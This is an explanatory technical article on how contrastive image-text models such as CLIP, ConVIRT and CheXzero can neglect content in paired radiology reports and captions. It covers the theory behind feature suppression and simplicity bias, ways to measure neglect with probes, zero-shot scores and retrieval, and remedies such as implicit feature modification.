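# Neglected content in contrastive image-text models and how to measure it

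## Image-report training and what neglect means

A contrastive image-text model consists of two neural networks trained together to learn which text belongs to which image. The training data are pairs, such as a photograph and its web caption or an X-ray and the radiologist's report. The pairing supplies the supervision, so nobody has to label anything by hand. The trained model can sort images into categories or find images that fit a written query.

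The text usually contains more information than the model needs to pair it with the right image. A radiology report may list half a dozen findings (individual clinical statements, such as "no pleural effusion" or "enlarged heart"), and two or three of them can be enough to distinguish that report from the others it is compared with. The model may then neglect the rest, meaning that it doesn't learn them even though the text contains them and the image shows them. A closely related term in the research literature, feature suppression, describes an encoder that uses some predictive features and discards others.

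Three models come up repeatedly in this field. *Contrastive Learning of Medical Visual Representations from Paired Images and Text* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) introduced ConVIRT for radiology. The model learned from about 217,000 pairs of chest X-rays and text in MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of X-rays and reports. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) simplified ConVIRT's method and used it to train CLIP on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. *Expert-level detection of pathologies from unannotated chest X-ray images via self-supervised learning* (Tiu, Talius and colleagues, 2022) introduced CheXzero, which starts from CLIP's weights and continues training on MIMIC-CXR.

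### Two encoders and one loss

The image encoder turns an image into a list of numbers, and a projection layer maps that list to a vector $v$ in a space of fixed dimension. A text encoder with its own projection layer maps the text to a vector $u$ in the same space. Scaling both vectors to length 1 makes their dot product equal to the cosine of the angle between them. The cosine is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. This cosine similarity is the model's only measure of how well an image and a text match.

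Training works on batches. Each step draws $N$ pairs, computes the cosine of every image with every text, and divides by a small positive number $\tau$, the temperature:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{v_i \cdot u_j}{\tau}$$

The symmetric contrastive loss is then

$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{s_{ij}}} + \log\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{s_{ji}}}\right]$$

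Here $v_i$ is the vector of image $i$, $u_j$ is the vector of text $j$, and $s_{ii}$ is the score of a true pair. The first fraction is the probability that the model assigns to the right text among all $N$ texts, given image $i$. The second is the probability that it assigns to the right image, given text $i$. Each row of the score table therefore has one correct text, which has match label 1. The other texts in the row have label 0 and are called negatives. CLIP weights the two directions equally, as above, while ConVIRT leaves the weight adjustable.

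A low temperature $\tau$ turns small differences in cosine into confident choices. For example, suppose an image in a batch of four has cosine 0.5 with its own text and 0.3 with each of the other three. At $\tau = 1$, the true text gets a probability of 0.29, barely above the 0.25 of a random guess. At $\tau = 0.1$, ConVIRT's setting, it gets 0.71. CLIP starts at 0.07 and learns the value during training. A model that has learned nothing spreads its probability evenly and has a loss of about $\log N$, which is a useful reference for diagnosing a failed training run.

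Batch size sets how hard the question is. ConVIRT's default is 32 pairs and CheXzero's best model used 64, whereas CLIP used 32,768.

### One report, one vector

An invented chest X-ray report makes four statements: "The heart is enlarged. There is no pleural effusion. There is a small nodule in the right upper lobe. A central line is in place." A pleural effusion is fluid around the lung, a nodule is a small round spot, and a central line is a catheter that ends in a large vein near the heart.

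Someone training an ordinary supervised classifier would turn this into four labels: heart 1, effusion 0, nodule 1, line 1. The loss would have one term for each finding. If the classifier always missed nodules, the nodule term would be high for every image with a nodule, however well the classifier did on hearts.

The contrastive loss has no separate term for the nodule. The text encoder compresses all four sentences into the single vector $u$, and the loss depends only on the scores $s_{ij}$. Suppose the cosine of this X-ray with its report is 0.5. That could reflect agreement on all four statements, or agreement on the heart and the catheter with no contribution from the nodule. The loss is the same in both cases if the other scores in the batch are the same. Radford and colleagues chose this objective because predicting the exact words of a caption proved slow to train, and predicting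 "which text as a whole" goes with the image was easier. In *SuperCLIP*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) attribute CLIP's weakness on details in web captions to the same choice, since the objective rewards only global similarity.

Models also differ in what text they give the text encoder. ConVIRT samples one sentence from the report at each step, so it would pick the nodule sentence about a quarter of the time. CheXzero uses only the impression, the radiologist's short summary at the end of the report, and cuts it off at 77 tokens (word pieces). If the nodule appeared only in the longer findings section, CheXzero's main training run would never include it. From here on, a "training target" is a piece of content that the image encoder could learn from the paired text actually used in training.

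### Three ways to read a trained model

A **zero-shot score** uses written prompts and no further training. For CLIP, Radford and colleagues embed the name of every class and pick the one closest to the image. That suits photographs of one object. It does not suit X-rays, where several findings can be present together, so Tiu and colleagues compare each finding only with its own negation. For the nodule the prompts would be "nodule" and "no nodule", with scores $s_+$ and $s_-$:

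$$p(\text{nodule}) = \frac{e^{s_+}}{e^{s_+} + e^{s_-}}$$

Researchers mostly summarise such scores over a test set with the AUC, which is the chance that a random X-ray with the finding scores above a random X-ray without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect ranking.

A **linear probe** instead tests the image encoder without using the text encoder. *Understanding Transferable Representation Learning and Zero-shot Transfer in CLIP* (2023) describes freezing the image encoder and training a logistic regression on its embeddings with labelled examples. If a weighted sum of the embedding's numbers separates nodules from non-nodules in new images, the embedding contains that information in a simple form. Zhang and colleagues applied their probe to the image encoder's output before the projection that produces $v$. This matters a little because a feature could be readable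 at that point and then be lost in the projection.

**Retrieval recall** measures how well a model matches images with their own texts. The test ranks all the texts in a test set by their cosine similarity to each image, and Recall@K is the share of images whose own text is in the top K. Recall from text to image is calculated the same way. The largest plain CLIP model that Zhao and colleagues trained ranked a correct caption first for 62.5% of the images in COCO, a standard set of captioned photographs, and the correct image first for 43.9% of the captions. Bleeker, Hendriksen and colleagues (2024) point out in *Demonstrating and Reducing Shortcuts in Vision-Language Representation Learning* that contrastive losses directly optimise this task. Good recall on new data therefore shows that the model learned the matching task it was trained on, but doesn't show which content it used to make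 the matches.

### What counts as neglect

A model neglects a training target when three things hold:

1. The paired text, as the text encoder receives it, contains the content.
2. The image shows the content in a form that an encoder of this kind can learn.
3. The trained model does not encode the content, or does not use it in matching.

The usual test of the second condition is a supervised baseline, in which the same backbone is trained on the same images, but directly on labels for the findings. Gao, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Contrastive Targets in Radiology Language-Image Pretraining*, used this baseline on MIMIC-CXR and found that a model trained with the standard contrastive recipe stayed well below it, even at the contrastive model's best checkpoint. That result is a mean over 14 classes, so a claim that one particular finding is neglected needs the comparison for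 that finding.

Several other failures look much like neglect in a table of results. Some content is not in the image. A radiologist may mention a nodule known from an earlier CT scan that nobody could find on this X-ray, and no change to the loss will help. Low resolution can have the same effect. Tiu and colleagues shrank every X-ray to 224 × 224 pixels, and name larger images as future work for catching smaller pathologies. The nodule in the invented report might fail the second condition for that reason alone. The supervised baseline has to use the same shrunken images, or detail lost in shrinking will look like neglect. Other content never appears in the training text, and Tiu and colleagues note that a model cannot be expected to detect it from a prompt.

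Wrong labels in the test set are another source of confusion. In ChestX-ray14, a widely used public collection, a program extracted the labels from reports. Some X-rays labelled with a pneumothorax (air around a collapsed lung) were taken after treatment, when the air had been drained and only the chest tube was visible. If a model answers "no pneumothorax" for such an image, the answer counts as a miss even though it may be correct.

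Neglect is selective, meaning that a model captures some content but misses the rest, so complete training failure is a different problem. When Gao and colleagues raised the batch size to 1,024 on MIMIC-CXR, the loss stayed near $\log 1024 \approx 6.9$ and the mean AUC stayed near chance. That model missed enlarged hearts as well as nodules.

People most often confuse neglect with reliance on a shortcut. Bleeker and colleagues define a shortcut as an easily learned feature that lowers the training loss but need not suffice for the task of interest. The central line could be one, because it is bright and man-made and therefore easy to match with the words "central line". If the model learns to rely on the central line and fails to encode the nodule as a result, the shortcut has caused neglect. But a model can rely on the central line and still encode the nodule. It can also fail to learn the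 nodule without any shortcut, for instance because nodules are too rare or too faint in the training data for the encoder to pick up.

### Not encoded, or encoded and not matched

The third condition covers two different faults. In one, the nodule leaves no usable trace in the image embedding. In the other, the trace is there, but it does not line up with the text vector for "nodule", so matching gets nothing from it. Reading the three AUCs for one finding side by side gives a first diagnosis:

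| Supervised baseline | Linear probe | Zero-shot score | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | High | Encoded and matched to text |
| High | High | Near 0.5 | Encoded but not matched to text, or a badly worded prompt |
| High | Near 0.5 | Near 0.5 | Not encoded |
| Near 0.5 | Near 0.5 | Near 0.5 | Not learnable from these images, or wrong labels |

Real values fall in between. The prompt caveat is serious because, as Tiu and colleagues warn, a model trained on reports that describe a condition without naming it may do badly when the prompt uses the name.

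ConVIRT's ablations show that image features can work well for classification but match text poorly. Zhang and colleagues tested retrieval with written descriptions of eight abnormalities and measured how many of the top ten images showed the right one; chance is 12.5%. Lowering the temperature from the default 0.1 to 0.01, with the same architecture and form of loss, cut the figure from 57.5% to 21.0%, while the AUC of a linear probe for pneumonia stayed at 0.907. The probe covers one condition and the retrieval test eight, so this does not prove the result for each finding, but the image features seem to have survived a change that badly damaged their match with text. The gap was wider in a baseline from the same paper that replaced the contrastive loss with a yes/no classifier for real and fake pairs. It reached a probe AUC of 0.858 on five chest findings, close to ConVIRT's 0.873, but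 only 14.5% on text-to-image retrieval.

CLIP has a milder version of the gap. On most of the datasets that Radford and colleagues tried, zero-shot accuracy was 10 to 25 percentage points below that of a linear classifier on the same features. Part of this difference is due to the linear classifier's training on labelled examples, which the zero-shot classifier did not have, rather than to the image-text matching.

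If the encoder has preserved information about the nodule, a probe trained on a modest set of labelled X-rays may recover it. If it hasn't, no prompt or probe will, and the encoder needs more training.

### Why an average can mislead

Most papers report a mean over findings. If a model has an AUC of 0.90 on thirteen findings and 0.50 (chance level) on a fourteenth, its mean AUC is 0.87, which looks respectable.

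CheXzero is a real example of this. Its mean AUC on five common findings is 0.889, which Tiu and colleagues describe as comparable to the performance of radiologists. They also tested it on 57 findings in PadChest, a Spanish collection with many more labels, and 19 scored below 0.700. CheXzero scored 0.766 on pneumothorax, compared with 0.873 for a supervised model trained on PadChest, though it scored higher than that model on oedema (fluid in the lungs). The pneumothorax gap suggests that the signal is learnable and that CheXzero missed some of it, but differences in the models' architecture and training data could also explain the gap.

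Chest X-ray models tend to do worse on small findings. In *XBench* (2025), a test of seven CLIP-style models on chest X-rays, the gains were largest for large, well-defined findings such as an enlarged heart. In *Benchmarking Classification Tasks of Chest X-ray AI*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested ten models, including CheXzero, on 12 datasets. With each threshold set to catch 95% of positive cases, the models correctly cleared 34% of negative cases for diffuse findings and 15% for focal ones, which include nodules. Some of the ten models were trained on labels without reports, so small findings are hard for both kinds of model, and only the shortfall against a supervised baseline can count as neglect.

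The most extreme example comes from outside contrastive training. In *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision–Language Models*, Kale and Bajwa (2026) asked yes/no questions of models that answer in sentences. Two of the models detected none of 432 pneumothoraces, although one of them detected 64% of infiltrations. A linear probe could still recover pneumothorax from the two models' internal states, and Kale and Bajwa attribute the failure partly to a weaker representation and partly to the output stage. The title slightly overstates how much the average hid, since both models scored barely above chance overall (0.534 and 0.518).

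A retrieval score is even worse than a mean AUC at revealing neglect. If an enlarged heart and a central line are enough to distinguish the invented report from the other candidates, the retrieval is a full success under Recall@1, whether or not the nodule contributed anything.

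## How a model can satisfy the contrastive loss and ignore content

Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021) showed in *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* that, under certain assumptions, a model can reach the minimum loss whether or not it learns a given feature. A model may therefore neglect some of the content in the reports even when training has fully minimized the loss.

Their analysis is about image-only training, where the model has to match each image with a randomly altered copy of itself (cropped, for example) instead of a text. The loss has the same form as the image-to-text half of the loss above.

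### Suppressing and distinguishing a feature

Robinson and colleagues describe an image by a list of features $z = (z^1, \dots, z^n)$, such as colour, shape and texture. Each feature takes its value independently of the others, and a function $g$ turns the list into an image $x = g(z)$. Different lists give different images, so the image determines the value of every feature. An encoder $f$ maps the image to a unit vector.

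Now take a set of features $S$ and compare the embeddings of images that have different values of $S$:

- The encoder **suppresses** $S$ if the embeddings have the same distribution whatever the value of $S$, that is, $P(f(x) \mid z^S = a) = P(f(x) \mid z^S = b)$ for all $a$ and $b$.
- The encoder **distinguishes** $S$ if the distributions for two different values never overlap.

If an encoder suppresses nodules in this sense, X-rays with a nodule have the same distribution in the embedding space as X-rays without one, so no probe could do better than an AUC of 0.5. If the encoder distinguishes nodules, a flexible enough probe could reach 1.0, though a linear one might not. Most real cases fall between these two, such as an encoder with a probe AUC of 0.8.

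The independence assumption also matters for radiology, because enlarged hearts and pleural effusions often occur together. An encoder that had learned only about hearts would still carry some information about effusions, so it wouldn't suppress them in the strict sense, even though it had learned nothing about what they look like.

### Why the minimum loss doesn't settle what a model learns

Robinson and colleagues prove in Proposition 1 that, for any feature $j$, one encoder that suppresses $j$ and another that distinguishes it both reach the minimum loss. The proof assumes that the number of negatives is unlimited, the encoder can be any function, the altered copy of an image keeps all its features, and each feature is spread evenly over a sphere of the same dimension as the embedding space.

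With unlimited negatives, and leaving out constants, the loss splits into two terms:

$$\mathcal{L}(f) = \frac{1}{2\tau}\,\mathbb{E}\,\lVert f(x)-f(x^+)\rVert^2 \;+\; \mathbb{E}_{x^+}\log \mathbb{E}_{x^-}\, e^{f(x^+)\cdot f(x^-)/\tau}$$

Here $x^+$ is the altered copy of $x$, and $x^-$ is an unrelated image. The first term, alignment, is zero when an image and its copy get the same vector. The second, uniformity, is lowest when the embeddings cover the sphere evenly. The proof then takes a few steps:

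1. Choose any single feature $k$, and let the encoder output the value of $z^k$ and nothing else. This works because $z^k$ is already a point on the sphere.
2. An image and its copy have the same $z^k$, so the alignment term is zero.
3. The values of $z^k$ cover the sphere evenly, so the uniformity term is at its minimum too.
4. The encoder therefore reaches the lowest possible loss. It distinguishes feature $k$ and, because the features are independent, it suppresses all the others.

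The encoder is optimal for any choice of $k$, but it distinguishes feature $j$ only when $k = j$ and suppresses it otherwise. The same construction works for images and reports if the reports state feature $k$ exactly, since both encoders can then output its value.

The proposition shows that suppressing solutions exist, but not that training reaches them. It also depends heavily on the fourth assumption. A feature that fills the whole embedding space can take an unlimited number of values, so it is enough to identify every image on its own, while a feature such as "enlarged heart" has only two values, too few to tell every image apart.

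A later result is more favourable to the contrastive loss. Gui, Ma and Ma (2025), in *Multi-modal contrastive learning adapts to intrinsic dimensions of shared latent variables*, study pairs of two data types with a learned temperature, as in CLIP. They assume that some pair of encoders can map both halves of every pair to the same point while keeping all the information the halves share. Under this assumption, any minimiser of the loss keeps as many dimensions as the shared content has. In one simulation, the two halves of each pair had 20 numbers each and shared two of them, and the trained model used two of the three dimensions available in the embedding. The mutual information between the two embeddings could also be unlimited in a model that squeezed the shared content onto a one-dimensional curve, so the loss does more than maximise mutual information.

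This doesn't contradict Proposition 1. In Robinson and colleagues' construction, one feature fills the entire embedding, whereas Gui and colleagues' simulation had room for more. But it does show that Proposition 1 doesn't mean that encoding more than the first sufficient cue never lowers the loss. It is less clear how far the newer theorem ensures that a model will encode a nodule. The theorem assumes unlimited data and encoders that can be any function, and Gui and colleagues leave finite samples to future work. It also counts dimensions of continuous variables, and a rare yes/no finding isn't naturally a continuous variable.

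*Addressing Feature Suppression in Unsupervised Visual Representations* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2020) argues that a model can also lose content without minimizing the loss. An encoder that uses only a few dimensions of its embedding has to discard information, but the best achievable loss improves very little once the number of dimensions is moderately large. Such an encoder can therefore be at a saddle point or local minimum with a near-minimal loss, and training may leave it there.

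### How much reward is left after an easy feature

Since findings have few values, the practical question is how strongly the loss still rewards learning further content once a model has learned an easy feature. Suppose a batch has 128 image-report pairs and the easy feature has 16 equally likely values, such as the combinations of four independent yes/no findings, each present in half of the X-rays. Suppose also that the model has learned this feature perfectly and nothing else, and that the temperature is low enough that reports with a different value get almost no probability.

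On average, $127/16 \approx 7.9$ of the other reports share the image's value. Adding the true report makes about 8.9 tied pairs, so the model can only divide its probability equally among them. Its loss stalls at $\ln 8.9 \approx 2.2$, down from $\ln 128 \approx 4.9$ at the start of training.

The gradient shows how much pressure remains. In the notation used for image-text pairs, the formula from Robinson and colleagues is

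$$\frac{\partial \ell_i}{\partial u_i} = -\frac{1-p_i}{\tau}\,v_i, \qquad \frac{\partial \ell_i}{\partial u_j} = \frac{p_j}{\tau}\,v_i$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the model gives to the true report and $p_j$ the probability that it gives to a wrong one. A training step pulls the true report towards the image with strength $1-p_i$ and pushes each wrong report away with strength $p_j$, both divided by $\tau$. In the example $p_i = 1/8.9 \approx 0.11$, so the pull is about 0.89. The pushes on the tied reports also add up to 0.89, and they cancel the pull for anything these reports have in common. Only content that differs between the true report and the tied ones can lower the loss, so the model still has a strong incentive to learn more.

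If the easy feature has 4,096 values instead (12 yes/no findings), only about 1.03 pairs are tied, and a gradient of about 0.03 remains.

| Batch size | Values of the easy feature | Tied pairs | Remaining loss | Remaining gradient (before division by $\tau$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 16 | 8.9 | 2.2 | 0.89 |
| 128 | 4,096 | 1.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 32,768 (CLIP) | 4,096 | 9.0 | 2.2 | 0.89 |

These figures use average counts, but the gradient varies between images. In the second row, about 97% of the images in a real batch have no tied report and get almost no gradient. Nearly all of the remaining 3% have one tied report and a gradient of 0.5. The true average is therefore about 0.015, half the figure in the table. In the first row, the correction is small, from 0.89 to 0.875.

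The gradient also doesn't measure how much learning any one finding would lower the loss. Starting from the first row, learning another independent finding that is present in half of the X-rays would lower the average loss by about 0.59. Learning a nodule that is present in 2% of them would lower it by about 0.06, because most images have no nodule, and knowing that rules out hardly any of the tied reports.

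By this arithmetic, larger batches should restore the incentive to learn, as the last row shows. But in *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses* (2020), Chen, Luo and Li added an easy feature made of random bits to images, and a few bits were enough to damage the learned features at every batch size they tried. Evidently, a model can fail to learn content even when learning it would lower the loss, partly because the optimizer is biased toward simple solutions.

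### Features that stay constant within a comparison

Proposition 2 covers features that don't help with matching. If the image, its match and all the negatives have the same values of the features $S$ within every comparison, then every encoder that minimises the loss suppresses $S$, even if those values change from one comparison to the next. This is stronger than Proposition 1, which shows only that some optimal encoders suppress a feature.

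To see why, fix $S$ at some value $a$. The comparison now depends only on the remaining features, and the loss is lowest when the embeddings of images with $S = a$ cover the whole sphere evenly. The same holds for any other value $b$. The two groups of embeddings therefore have the same distribution, which is the definition of suppression. (In the appendix, the uniformity term of this loss has the opposite sign from the main text. The proof needs the sign in the main text.)

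Only some real batches meet this condition. A finding present in 1% of X-rays is absent from about 53% of random batches of 64, the size Tiu and colleagues used for CheXzero. The finding is constant in those batches, so a report that correctly rules it out is no easier to match than one that doesn't mention it. The other batches still reward the model for learning the finding, so the proposition describes a pressure towards neglect but doesn't predict complete suppression.

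### Trifeature and STL-digits

Robinson and colleagues tested these ideas on two artificial datasets. Trifeature consists of 100,000 images, each showing one of ten shapes in one of ten colours and one of ten textures. Each STL-digits image shows a photograph of an object overlaid with a grid of nine copies of a handwritten digit. They trained encoders with SimCLR, a standard image-only contrastive method that matches altered copies of the same image, and measured how well a linear probe could predict each feature from the encoders' outputs. SimCLR usually changes the colours in these copies, which would have made colour useless for matching, so they switched off the colour changes for Trifeature.

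Robinson and colleagues first asked whether a lower contrastive loss goes with better features. Across 33 encoders trained on Trifeature with different settings, a lower loss went with fewer errors on colour but more on shape and texture. Across seven encoders on STL-digits, it went with fewer errors on the digits but more on the objects. Seven encoders is a small sample. They also computed every loss at a temperature of 0.5, even for encoders trained at other temperatures, so some encoders were judged on a loss they weren't trained to minimise. The results show that a lower loss can go with worse features, but they are weak evidence that lowering the loss made the features worse.

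Changing the difficulty of the matching task gave a clearer result. Robinson and colleagues varied the temperature and how often they sampled hard negatives, which are images that the current encoder represents as similar to the one being matched. With a high temperature and few hard negatives, the Trifeature encoders represented colour well but shape and texture badly. Lowering the temperature or sampling more hard negatives improved shape and texture but made colour worse. STL-digits showed the same trade-off between digits and objects. When the task was too easy, a probe identified objects less well from the trained encoder than from the same network before training.

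A rough calculation shows how temperature can have this effect. Each image in these experiments had 1,022 negatives, and about 102 of them would share its colour. Suppose an encoder encodes only colour, with vectors at right angles for different colours. At a temperature of 0.5, about 45% of the probability goes to wrong images of the same colour, and most of the rest goes to images of other colours, which the encoder can already tell apart. At 0.05, 99% goes to wrong images of the same colour, so training concentrates on comparisons in which colour is constant. By Proposition 2, the encoder's representation of colour should then get worse.

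Proposition 1 can't fully explain the Trifeature results. With about 102 negatives of the same colour, colour alone was far from enough to match an image, so the loss still rewarded shape and texture. But the encoders trained on the easier task represented shape and texture poorly. The rest of the explanation must come from how training proceeds.

These experiments date from 2021 and used small networks on artificial images. Later work confirmed that suppression happens but found that its severity depends on the method. *Learning the Unlearned* (2024) reports severe suppression with SimCLR and milder suppression with MoCo-v2, another image-only contrastive method. On one simple test, the score for the suppressed feature was 0.10 with SimCLR and 0.77 with MoCo-v2.

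### Implicit feature modification

Harder comparisons helped some features at the expense of others, so Robinson and colleagues looked for a way to add pressure without the trade. Their method, implicit feature modification, makes each comparison harder along whatever direction the encoder is currently using. Applied to image-text pairs, it works as follows:

1. Encode the batch and compute the cosines $c_{ij}$ between images and texts as usual.
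2. Find the change to the text vectors, of size at most $\varepsilon$, that would raise the loss the most. By the gradient formula above, this means moving the true text directly away from the image's vector and every other text directly towards it.
3. Because the image's vector has length 1, this lowers the cosine of the true pair by exactly $\varepsilon$ and raises every other cosine by $\varepsilon$. The loss for image $i$ becomes

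$$\ell_\varepsilon = -\log \frac{e^{(c_{ii}-\varepsilon)/\tau}}{e^{(c_{ii}-\varepsilon)/\tau} + \sum_{j \neq i} e^{(c_{ij}+\varepsilon)/\tau}}$$

4. Average this with the ordinary loss and train on the result.

In the earlier batch of four, an image had cosine 0.5 with its own text and 0.3 with the other three. At $\tau = 0.1$, the true text had a probability of 0.71. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, all four cosines become 0.4, the probability drops to 0.25, and the pull on the true text rises from 0.29 to 0.75. The model therefore has to use additional evidence for a match it had nearly learned. The method needs two extra lines of code and adds no computation.

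On Trifeature, implicit feature modification improved the probe's accuracy on colour, shape and texture simultaneously at all three temperatures that Robinson and colleagues tried. On STL-digits, it improved accuracy on objects only slightly, but did not reduce accuracy on digits. They also tested it on chest CT scans from COPDGene, a chronic lung disease study of about 9,000 people. There, the share of variance in a measure of lung function explained by the features rose from 0.566 to 0.615. Gains on the other outcomes were mostly smaller, and not all were statistically significant.

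The method shifts all the scores by a fixed amount. Despite its name, it doesn't pick out a particular feature, so someone worried about nodules could not use it to target them. Robinson and colleagues acknowledge that it gives no direct way to tell which features the shift has removed.

Bleeker and colleagues later tested the method on images and captions with a planted shortcut. It recovered part of the performance that a fine-tuned CLIP model had lost to the shortcut. On Flickr30k, a set of captioned photographs, CLIP ranked a correct caption first for 73.8% of images with the method, 57.9% without it, and 86.9% when there was no shortcut. The method did not help VSE++, a smaller model trained from scratch, whose recall stayed near zero. On data without a shortcut, it made VSE++ slightly worse.

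The shift may have failed because it was too small. The best setting for VSE++ was $\varepsilon = 0.05$, which narrows the gap between the true cosine and the others by 0.1. A shortcut unique to each pair can open a much wider gap, in which case the modified loss puts hardly more pressure on the model than the original.

### Several captions for one image

Bleeker and colleagues also give a theoretical argument about images with more than one text. Many caption datasets have five captions for each image, and training uses one at a time. ConVIRT similarly samples single sentences from a report. One training step might pair the invented X-ray with "The heart is enlarged", and a later one might pair it with the nodule sentence.

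The argument uses mutual information, written $I$, which measures how much one quantity tells us about another. For an image with captions $A$ and $B$, let $S$ now stand for the information that the image shares with both captions, $C_A$ for what it shares only with $A$, and $C_B$ for what it shares only with $B$. Bleeker and colleagues use three definitions:

- An image representation is **sufficient** for caption $A$ if it keeps everything that the image shares with $A$, which amounts to $C_A + S$.
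- It is **minimally sufficient** if it also contains no more information about the image than any other sufficient representation.
- It is **task-optimal** if it is sufficient for every caption, so that it keeps $C_A + C_B + S$.

The theorem states that contrastive training with several captions produces minimally sufficient representations and never task-optimal ones. It depends on the premise that training produces a minimally sufficient representation for a single caption. Given that premise, the proof is short. If caption $B$ adds anything of its own, then $C_B > 0$, so $C_A + C_B + S > C_A + S$.

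The premise comes from Wang, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Minimal Sufficient Representation in Contrastive Learning*. They argue, but don't prove, that a well-trained encoder with enough capacity captures all the information that two views share, and that its representation is approximately minimal because all the supervision for one view comes from the other. They do prove that a minimally sufficient representation does worse on tasks that need information found in only one view. In image-text training, that information would be content that the text never mentions, and losing it isn't neglect as defined here.

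Bleeker and colleagues say that the loss has no explicit constraint that compresses information. It still exerts some indirect pressure to compress because, as Gui and colleagues point out, content that appears in only one half of a pair prevents the two vectors from matching exactly. But this pressure acts on the final vector $v$ and not directly on the encoder's output before the projection.

A more serious problem is that the theorem assumes a fixed caption. The encoder receives only the image, so its output can't depend on which caption it will have to match. If one caption mentions a red car and another mentions a street, a vector that can match either needs to encode both the colour and the street. The same applies to ConVIRT's sampled sentences. The loss rewards encoding the nodule whenever the nodule sentence is sampled, though this happens less often than if every text mentioned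 it. A representation that is sufficient for a randomly chosen caption therefore has to keep what is specific to each caption, which largely removes the conflict in the theorem.

The experiments in the same paper also count against the premise. VSE++ lost almost everything except the planted shortcut, including content shared by all five captions. A sufficient representation would have kept that content, so the trained model was not minimally sufficient for any caption. Bleeker and colleagues similarly conclude that the loss captures only the easy features needed to minimise it.

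Bleeker and colleagues planted the same shortcut in all the captions of an image, so their experiments could not measure how much caption-specific content survives. It is therefore still unclear whether training on several captions causes its own kind of neglect. They list this as a limitation and suggest planting a different shortcut in each caption to find out.

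## Why easy features are learned and harder ones lost

When several encoders can reach the same low loss, the training procedure determines which one results. Gradient descent, the standard procedure, changes the weights in small steps, each in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. Researchers call its tendency to find simple solutions **simplicity bias**. Because of this bias, a model usually learns the easy features in its data first and sometimes never learns the others.

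### Four meanings of "easy"

Researchers use "easy" for at least four different properties of a feature:

- **Readable before training:** a probe can already find the feature in the output of the untrained encoder.
- **High variance:** the feature makes a large difference between one image and the next.
- **Frequent:** many images contain it.
- **Correlated with the pairing:** the text mentions the feature when the image shows it, and not otherwise.

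A feature can rank high on one of these properties and low on another. In a hypothetical collection, 30% of X-rays show a central line and 2% show a nodule. The reports mention only 60% of the lines, because the ward already knows about them, but 90% of the nodules, because they need follow-up. No report mentions a line or nodule that isn't there.

| | Central line | Nodule |
|---|---|---|
| Readable before training | Probably, as it is bright with sharp edges | Probably not, as it is small and faint |
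| Variance (present = 1, absent = 0) | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| Frequency | 30% | 2% |
| Correlation between image and report | 0.72 | 0.95 |

The nodule is harder by every measure except the last. A frequent feature can also have low variance. In an intensive care unit where 98% of patients have a central line, the line's variance is only 0.02, the same as the nodule's.

Whether a feature is readable before training depends on the initial weights. In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) trained a network to tell dogs from cats on photographs in which 95% of the cats but 5% of the dogs were dark. The network relied on colour when it started from random weights, but relied more on the animal when it started from weights pretrained on ImageNet, a large labelled collection that includes many dogs and cats. CheXzero starts from CLIP's weights, so which features it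 learns easily depends partly on what CLIP learned from web captions.

### The solution with the smallest weights

Xue, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?*, worked out which features survive in a simple model of image-only contrastive training. They describe an image as

$$x = y\,\phi_1 v_1 + y_{\text{sub}}\,\phi_2 v_2 + \rho_k\,\phi_k v_k + \text{noise}$$

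Each $v$ is a separate direction in the data, and each $\phi$ is the strength of a feature. The class $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$, say dog or cat. The subclass $y_{\text{sub}}$ could be fluffy or not fluffy. The third term is an irrelevant feature, such as a grass or forest background. There are $K-2$ irrelevant features, and each image has just one of them, so the variance of irrelevant feature $k$ is $\phi_k^2/(K-2)$.

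The encoder is linear, $f(x) = Wx + b$, with $p$ outputs. It minimises a spectral contrastive loss, which has no temperature and doesn't scale the vectors to length 1:

$$\mathcal{L} = -2\,\mathbb{E}\left[f(x)\cdot f(x^+)\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[(f(x)\cdot f(x^-))^2\right]$$

Suppose one output encodes a single feature with variance $s^2$ and weight $w$, and that altered copies of an image preserve the feature perfectly. The output contributes $-2w^2s^2 + w^4s^4$ to the loss, which has its minimum of $-1$ at $w = 1/s$. Every such feature can therefore lower the loss by the same amount, but a feature with lower variance needs a larger weight to do it. If the embedding has one dimension left, and the line and nodule are equally strong when present, encoding the line takes a weight of about 2.2 and encoding the nodule takes about 7.1. The **minimum-norm solution**, which is the lowest-loss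 encoder with the smallest sum of squared weights, therefore encodes the line.

Theorem 5.1 generalises this to an embedding with $p \le K$ dimensions. The relevant list contains the variances of all the features and the value 1 for a constant output, which takes up its own dimension. If the class feature's variance isn't among the $p$ largest values in this list, the minimum-norm solution doesn't encode the feature at all, even though another solution with the same loss does. In simulations with gradient descent, the weights stopped aligning with the class feature once an irrelevant feature had more variance.

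The theorem suggests a larger embedding should help. Xue and colleagues tested this on MNIST RandBit, a set of handwritten digit images with an extra channel containing a random number. More random bits made the digits harder to recover from the embedding, and a larger embedding generally made them easier to recover. They then added random bits to CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. Widening the whole network 32-fold raised accuracy on the finer labels from 34.4% to 76.7%. Widening only the last block raised accuracy to 58.1%. This second test is more informative, because a wider network would probably do better on ordinary photographs too.

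A larger embedding doesn't always help. Theorem 5.4 considers a case with so many irrelevant features that each training image has its own. Altered copies of an image preserve that feature but slightly disturb the class feature. The minimum-norm solution then ignores the class feature, regardless of the embedding's size. Xue and colleagues use this result to explain why enlarging the embedding didn't solve the problem on MNIST RandBit when the extra channel had 15 random bits.

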